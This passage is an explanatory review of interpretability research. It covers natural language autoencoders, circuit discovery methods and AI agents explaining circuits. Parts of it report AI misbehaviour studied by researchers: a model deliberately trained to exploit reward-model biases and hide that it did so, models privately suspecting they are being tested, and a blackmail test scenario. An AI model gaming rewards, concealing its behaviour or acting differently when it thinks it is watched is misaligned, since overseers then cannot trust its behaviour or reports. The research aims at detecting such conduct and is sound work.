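Questions with known answers cover only a small part of what an activation might hold, and nobody has a correct description of an arbitrary activation to train on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic removed the need for correct descriptions by scoring a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

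A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector, with the activation h in place of one token. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

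‖h − ĥ‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0.7 means that the NLA removes 70% of the error that remains when one guesses the mean.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, because a small change to its weights makes a small, calculable change to the error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, which affects the error only through the text it writes. It samples each token from its probabilities, and gradients can't pass through that sampling as they can through an SAE's list of numbers. The team therefore uses reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. Training then makes the better explanations more probable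 and the worse ones less so.

Plain copies of the subject model write nonsense at first because they weren't trained to take an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer was trained to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor was trained to do the reverse. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the lists. In early runs without the initial training, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The reconstruction score doesn't reward readability, so the readable English comes from the initial training and the penalty.

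### What the explanations get right

The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the text implies. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two models has the better NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that the explanations improve during training, but don't rule out text inversion.

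The reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than on a private code the two models might have developed. The FVE fell only slightly when the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French.

In one investigation, the explanations led to a cause that people could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

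### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers test models in staged situations, but a model that recognizes the staging may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a transcript of this test, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

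To measure how common this is, the team took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and had a judge model look for references to being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the judge found at least one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

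Nobody can observe whether the model really suspects a test. The team therefore changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion:

| Change | Effect on measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, seven of which had no spoken awareness at all; 4% in internal coding sessions and under 1% in ordinary chats |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose and fell as expected on all six tests |
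| Rewriting prompts to look like real requests | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with some differences within the noise |

The comparison with real use is essential, because looking at 50 explanations gives the judge 50 chances of a false alarm. If only 0.3% of explanations mentioned a test by mistake, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware would be

1 − 0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

Errors at that rate would also have shown up in ordinary chats, and they didn't. But the verbalizer may make this mistake more often on benchmark questions because they are recognizable as test questions. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens seldom included any from the sentence that expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare conditions and don't treat 20% as the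 model's actual degree of belief.

### The auditing game

The team also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent find out why a model misbehaves. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught the target to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned of these biases and was exploiting them.

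Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time. SAEs found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The NLA wasn't trained on the invented documents either, but its two models started as copies of the target, so they began with the target's knowledge.

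Even so, the agents with an NLA failed in at least 85% of runs. They also had help that a real auditor might lack, because the team read activations from a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the study almost immediately and the NLA added nothing.

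An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often can't afford to train a new NLA for it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an existing NLA works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they tried. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers that hadn't been retrained named the secret word of 12 fine-tuned models at 14% to 27% of token positions. The models give hints about the word but never write it, so the verbalizers can't have copied it, though they may have guessed it from the hints.

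### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

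They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. True claims mattered more than false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, but the pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. These results all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has measured how often the explanations are wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what auditors want to know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post announcing public NLAs for two open models on Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn users about such made-up claims and ask researchers for tests that are harder to game.

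### Does a good reconstruction make an explanation true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that says what the activation does. In their example, an explanation names the words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the trigger words to find the right region of activation space, in which case deleting the rest wouldn't lower the score. If the rest does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how it changes the vector, not on whether it is true. A false account of the activation's purpose could therefore score just as well if it produced the same vector.

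They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have refuted the explanation, because the answer might not have changed.

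The obvious objection is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene, by editing words in the explanations. In the first experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

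Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

In the second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result is better evidence than the couplet, because "mouse" could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, while "penalty" doesn't name an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice of number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not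 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the behaviour, but argue that this shows only a causal link between the activation and the choice. It doesn't show whether the activation holds a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The difference vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. They make the same point about evaluation awareness, since an activation that only registered benchmark formatting or an artificial prompt would have passed all three of the team's checks.

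The original paper's best reply is that its case also rested on evidence other than reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective forces an explanation to be true, and they use NLAs to generate hypotheses that they then check by other means. For example, the faulty training data behind the Russian replies existed regardless of the reconstruction score. This answers the charge that they mistook a good score for proof, but it doesn't help when no other check is available, as is often true of hidden motives in a real model. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the editing method more systematically. An auditor would change one claim about what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether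 it behaves as the claim predicts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows why the second step matters, with a case in which the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

### Can a reader tell true from false?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves part of this argument. If the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would be exactly as good, but every human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. The paraphrasing tests make such a wholesale swap unlikely in Anthropic's NLAs, but they don't catch false claims in plain English.

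Denamganaï therefore tested readers directly, using public NLAs for two open models. A judge model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list that also contained versions with one or two altered details. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge that gets the wrong evidence:

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

| What the judge read | Gain |
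|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |
| NLA explanation | 12% for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% for Gemma-3-12B |
| Answer from an activation oracle | 19% |
| Logit lens | At most 7% |

When the false options described entirely different conversations, the gain for Qwen was 58% to 74%. The explanations identify the conversation but lose most of the details. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction and Anthropic's advice to read for themes. Denamganaï also cites an NLA that other researchers started training on implausible claims. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard NLA, but judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

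A harder case is a fact that the conversation doesn't settle, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could find this information in both models' activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

### Rewarding more than reconstruction

There is evidence that NLAs can provide information that a model doesn't get from reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently held information that the model didn't use when asked directly. The much stronger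 Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor could have answered these questions by giving the text to a stronger model.

The same study followed 12 NLAs through training. All the test scores rose steeply over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at showing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer replaces such information with details that improve the reconstruction more. Scores on their test of whether a hint had misled the model stopped improving after 100 steps. They suggest that the activations may not contain this information, but Denamganaï's probe found it in the activations of two other models, so the explanations may be leaving it out.

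Bazzani and Mossing also changed the verbalizer's input and what it was rewarded for. Giving it activations from many layers made it better at finding concepts that the model represents early on. Averaging activations over a stretch of text takes less computation, which matters for long transcripts because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of one longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging helped reveal when a model had spent a whole passage inventing a result, but it made secret words harder to find, since the explanations mentioned them mostly at the start of the model's reply.

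To reduce false claims, they added a judge model that rewards true statements and penalizes false ones. Using the judge for the last 50 steps of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but using it from the beginning made them vague and full of hedges. The judge can only reward claims it can verify against the text, so it can't correct the verbalizer's descriptions of what the model believes or intends.

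## Can AI find and explain the circuit behind a behaviour?

A neuron label or activation description covers one place in a network, but a behaviour usually depends on many components working together. To explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John", Wang and colleagues had to locate 26 attention heads and then work out what each one does. Search programs, which involve no language model, now do much of the locating. Working out what each component does requires hypotheses and custom experiments, and researchers have begun to give that job to AI agents.

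### Testing one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that people who found circuits by hand followed much the same routine. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a way to measure it, and decided which parts of the network to treat as units. Then they repeatedly patched those units and discarded whatever made no difference. The paper's method, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), automates the patching.

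ACDC treats the network as a graph of heads and MLPs. Each component can read what all earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. The program works backwards:

1. Run the model on altered prompts that don't call for the behaviour, and save the activations.
2. Start at the output with every connection in place.
3. Take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the saved value.
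4. If this moves the output distribution further from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing all of a component's incoming connections, move to the component before it, and continue until the input.

The distance between the full model's next-token probabilities P and the circuit's probabilities Q is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

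D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

As an invented example, suppose τ is 0.01 and the distance so far is 0.050. A connection is removed if removing it raises the distance to 0.054, because the increase is smaller than τ, but kept if removing it would raise the distance to 0.090. Since τ is compared only with the latest increase, small increases can add up. A thousand removals that each add 0.004 would raise the distance by 4.

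In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which people had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the published circuit. But on IOI, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads unless the threshold was very small. The results also depended on the replacement values. On two tiny networks with known circuits, ACDC did poorly when the replacements were activations from other prompts and perfectly when they were zeros. ACDC also has to run the model separately for each connection, so it is slow on large models.

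### Estimating every connection at once

Attribution patching replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate. Let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let e be the activation that a connection carries. Then

change in L ≈ (e on altered prompt − e on clean prompt) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the effect on L of a tiny change in each number in e, and the formula multiplies it by the actual change. Getting the activations takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all connections. The method therefore needs only three passes, however many connections there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top ones, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). On two of three tasks, EAP's circuits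 matched those found by people more closely than ACDC's did.

The individual estimates were poor, though. On the task where Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. The formula assumes that L changes in a straight line, but it often doesn't. Suppose that L changes by 2λ − λ² as a connection moves from its clean value (λ = 0) to its altered one (λ = 1). The true effect is 1, but the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is 2. EAP also fails when the gradient is zero, so it can't use ACDC's own metric, the KL divergence. That divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every connection would score zero.

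A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points along the way. In the example, the gradients at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average exactly 1. This takes a few more passes, but the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of connections.

ACDC and EAP usually return a diagram of heads and MLPs, which someone still has to interpret. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use units that are easier to interpret. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with sparse features similar to those of an SAE, run a single prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. The "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin came from such a graph. Each graph covers one prompt and describes the substitute model, so findings from it need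 to be checked on the original.

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one agent to remove connections across many behaviours, and the learned procedure also worked on behaviours that weren't used in training.

### Measuring whether a circuit is enough

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's score and the full model's. Later work mostly uses a ratio. If m is the logit difference, then

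f = (m of circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of full model − m with everything ablated)

In a hypothetical case where the circuit scores 2.9, the full model scores 3.5 and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5, f is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that suppress the right answer.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG circuits with 5% of connections had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on the kind of data used to find them, and none scored below 0.3. Of the 59 EAP circuits, 17 scored below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model.

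Any such comparison depends on the size of the circuit, since a larger one keeps more of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of connections to all of them. If k is the share kept, they report two summaries:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards finding components that help the model get the answer, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes, and 0 is best. The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours and grade-school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It also includes a small network with a known IOI circuit, where the score is the chance that a real circuit connection ranks above another connection:

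| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, colours, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

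EAP-IG did best on average. Selecting whole components did badly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. A separate part of the benchmark, on locating concepts, is relevant to the dispute over units because SAE features did no better there than the plain dimensions of the activations.

Surprisingly, the exact method did worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because the exact method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. Another possible reason is that it measures each connection's effect with all the others intact, and the combined effect of several connections isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

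*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that patching GPT-2's backup name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the primary name movers reduced it by only 0.14 because the backups took over. This misleadingly made the backups look more important than the primary heads. Also holding later components at their original values, in a sample of the tests, changed the reductions to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads. The paper's program, JuntaLearner, patches sets of components instead of single ones. It starts with large sets to reveal joint effects, then uses smaller sets to distinguish the components within them.

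### Higher scores, but unstable circuits

Scores on MIB have risen since its release. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the rankings of several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) then beat all the methods it was compared with. In October 2026, JuntaLearner beat the published circuits from Matryoshka attribution on CMD.

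A circuit can score a higher CPR by exaggerating the model's behaviour. For IOI on GPT-2, the best averaged ranking raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, which means that its circuits, averaged over sizes, prefer the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. Such circuits may help someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour, but they describe the model poorly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both summaries weight the step from 1% to 2% of components the same as the step from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. They add a test of whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and subtract the damage the removal does to other tasks.

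The circuit also changes with the data used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a connection's importance varies from input to input even when researchers measure it exactly. Researchers then average over a limited sample and apply a cutoff, so small fluctuations produce different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a method related to EAP-IG whose circuits generally overlapped more from one sample to the next but weren't consistently more faithful.

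A circuit that agrees more closely with the human-found one can also be less faithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compared versions of EAP on IOI, and all of them fully restored the behaviour in a patching test. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the version that overlapped most with the published heads kept 0.22 of the behaviour, while plain EAP kept 0.88.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges faithfulness as a measure of circuits. The researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits that search programs had found for four language-model tasks. They ranked the circuits in each pair by KL divergence from the full model, and then by how often they gave the right kind of answer on new prompts (for most tasks, the model's own answer). The two rankings disagreed in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on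 the search program. Geng and colleagues attribute this to patching, which gives the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't normally receive, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to those inputs. As evidence, they restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the KL ranking was persistently wrong, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

They selected those 100 cases, so the 96% isn't a general rate. Some disagreement is also expected, because KL divergence covers the whole distribution and their check counts only final answers. The check also uses patching, so it doesn't show how the undisturbed model behaves. The choice of replacement values still clearly matters. In a test with deliberately altered circuits for the "1517" task, the rankings disagreed in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were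 zeros.

### Networks built around a known circuit

When an automated method and human researchers find different circuits for the same behaviour, either could be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by building transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

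One of their programs calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it computes:

is_x = 0, 1, 0

output = 0, 1/2, 1/3

An MLP in the first layer produces is_x. A head in the second layer attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and so averages their is_x values. At the third position, for instance, it averages 0, 1 and 0. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the result.

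No trained network is this tidy. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to follow the same programs. They picked a component for each program variable and then minimized a weighted sum of three losses:

loss = error on the task + error after matching swaps + w × change after outside swaps

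A matching swap replaces a variable in the program with its value on another input, does the same to the corresponding network component, and compares the two outputs. Matching swaps alone would let components outside the intended circuit influence the answer too, so an outside swap patches one of those components and penalizes any change in the output. The published set contains 86 small networks, one of which follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

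On 16 of these networks, ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly. This reverses the ranking that Syed and colleagues got when they used circuits found by humans as the reference. But EAP depends on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every swap test. EAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to how the networks were made. The networks' circuits also aren't perfectly known, because components outside them had no effect when replaced by their averages but did when set to zero.

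### From a list of parts to an explanation

To test whether AI agents can work out what the parts of a circuit do, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the InterpBench circuits. They left out IOI because a model may have memorized the published account. The circuits contain 163 components, 120 of them MLPs and 43 attention heads. Most are tiny, with 1.94 components on average and ten at most. The team traced each component back to a variable in the program, described its job in a sentence and gave it one of five tags:

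| Tag | What the component does | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Signals whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), gets the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It handles one component at a time. In the observation stage, it plans what to measure, writes and runs Python code, and summarizes the results, but does not intervene on the network. It then proposes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. In the validation stage, it must plan and run at least one intervention, such as patching or ablation, and decide whether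 the result supports the hypothesis. Ambiguous results count as refutations. If the hypothesis is refuted, the agent can see it when proposing the next one. It can try up to three hypotheses per component.

The agent sees the five tags only after it has finished studying every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses. It then tags and describes each component and states what task the whole circuit performs.

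### The running fraction, step by step

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying model, HyVE ran this loop on the trained version of the "x" network. It recorded the first-layer MLP's output on four tokens. The output for "x" was a distance of about 2.65 from the others, while the other three outputs were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.

HyVE hypothesised that the MLP detects whether the current token is "x" and writes the same signal at every position. If so, patching the MLP output from a "c" token into an "x" token should make the network treat the "x" as a "c". This patch had about 97% of the full effect, and the reverse patch had about 99%. HyVE accepted the hypothesis and correctly tagged the MLP as an indicator.

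It did less well with the second-layer head. HyVE said that the head calculates the running fraction from the is_x signals, which is right, but also that it attends more to positions containing "x". In fact it attends equally to all positions so far. The difference matters, because if the head gave "x" double weight, its average for c, x, a would be

(0 + 2 × 1 + 0) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 1/2

when the right answer is 1/3. HyVE's experiment could not expose the error. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the effect varied with the running fraction, which would happen under either attention pattern. The description earned half marks. HyVE nonetheless stated the overall task correctly, as the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

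### How well the agents did

The tags can be checked against an exact answer key, but the descriptions have to be scored by a judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every component description as wrong, partly correct or correct (0, 0.5 or 1 after rescaling) and every task description as right or wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores because they judged that crediting a false explanation does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. Taking the lower score also stops a judge from raising the score of its own model family.

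To check the judges, two people rated the outputs for 17 components from ten tasks without knowing which model had written them. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed closely with each other (0.83 on components and 0.96 on tasks), and the lower of their scores agreed well with the lower of the judges' scores (0.76 and 0.80). The judges are therefore a reasonable stand-in for people who have the same scoring rules and answer key.

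| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Cost of all 84 circuits | $77 | $148 | $34 | Self-hosted |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator. Someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, without running anything, would get

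(32 + 72) / 163 = 64%

Qwen barely beats this baseline, and Claude beats it by 15 points. The agents weren't using this shortcut, because they didn't know how common each tag was, but a component's type alone still reveals a good deal about its tag.

Task accuracy is also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent could guess the task from the examples it is given. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it found. On 31 tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77% using the same model as HyVE but no prescribed loop. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four. HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions.

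The component descriptions are the best measure of what the agents learned from the network, and even the top two models averaged just under 0.6 on them. When the team removed validation and used the first hypothesis unchanged, the description scores fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.46 to 0.45 for GPT-5.4. So validation helps, but most of the score comes from a good first guess. The answer key can confirm such guesses here, but on a real model researchers would need experiments to know which ones were right.

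### Where the loop breaks down

The first hypotheses were seldom the problem. On the 17-component sample, one of the researchers judged that all but one of each proprietary model's hypotheses followed fully from the agent's observations, compared with only 41% of Qwen's. Qwen's observations were often valid but generic, and it added details that the observations didn't support.

More often, the planned experiment did not test the hypothesis. In a network that flags spam words, an agent saw only that an MLP was strongly active at all positions, but proposed that it combined information from previous tokens. The agent planned to patch the MLP on spam words and ablate one neuron. These interventions could show that the MLP matters, but not where its information comes from. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave GPT-5.4's plans 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. Raters agreed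 much less about plans than about descriptions, so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences between the models.

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs ended in an error. The agents got array shapes wrong, misused library functions, miscounted positions because of the marker at the start of each text, or did not store the result where HyVE reads it. They could see the error message and retry up to five times per stage. After that, they had to draw a conclusion from the evidence they had.

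Some components therefore ended without a supported hypothesis. GPT-5.4 left more components in this state than Claude or Gemini did, and Qwen left many. HyVE keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on, so its final account can include claims that its own experiment refuted. Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to a human reviewer. Better tools could probably fix many of the coding errors, and stronger models have appeared since. Designing an experiment to distinguish two similar explanations is harder to automate with a library function.

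### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from a normally trained model. Llama-3-8B can complete "A+B+C=" with the right sum, and earlier work by Mamidanna and colleagues had located the parts responsible. Khan's team picked ten components and ran its own interventions to work out their roles. Five are heads that carry the three numbers to the final position. Switching off the head for A cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%, and switching off the head for B cuts it to 37%. C has a main head and two backups, so switching off the main one lowers accuracy by only 25 points. One MLP is also needed for full accuracy.

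The other four components are decoys. Their outputs appear to point to the answer under the logit lens, but switching off any one of them makes almost no difference.

Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Validation led Claude to correct its first explanation of one of C's backup heads. Claude saw the head attending to C and proposed that it was a main carrier, in which case switching it off should reduce accuracy, but accuracy didn't fall. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, switched it off together with the other two C heads, and saw accuracy fall further. Patching one component at a time would have made this head look unimportant.

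Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, narrowly ahead of Claude, but came last here. It often treated a logit-lens reading, or the position a head attends to, as proof that a component causes the answer. The small InterpBench circuits give little practice at avoiding this mistake, since they contain only components that the program needs. The ranking of the three models could easily change, since this test used only one circuit and ten components. In both tests, people had already located the circuit, so neither shows how an agent would handle a list from ACDC or EAP-IG with missing or wrongly included parts.

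## Can agents find the right function or feature on their own?

Khan and colleagues gave their agent a list of components that people had already located. An agent studying an unfamiliar model would also have to decide where to look. Two benchmarks test parts of this search, and both withhold the reference answer until the agent submits its own. In FIND, the agent chooses which inputs to try on an unknown function. In SAEScientist-Bench, it searches 131,072 SAE features for the one that best represents a given concept.

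### Functions that imitate parts of a network

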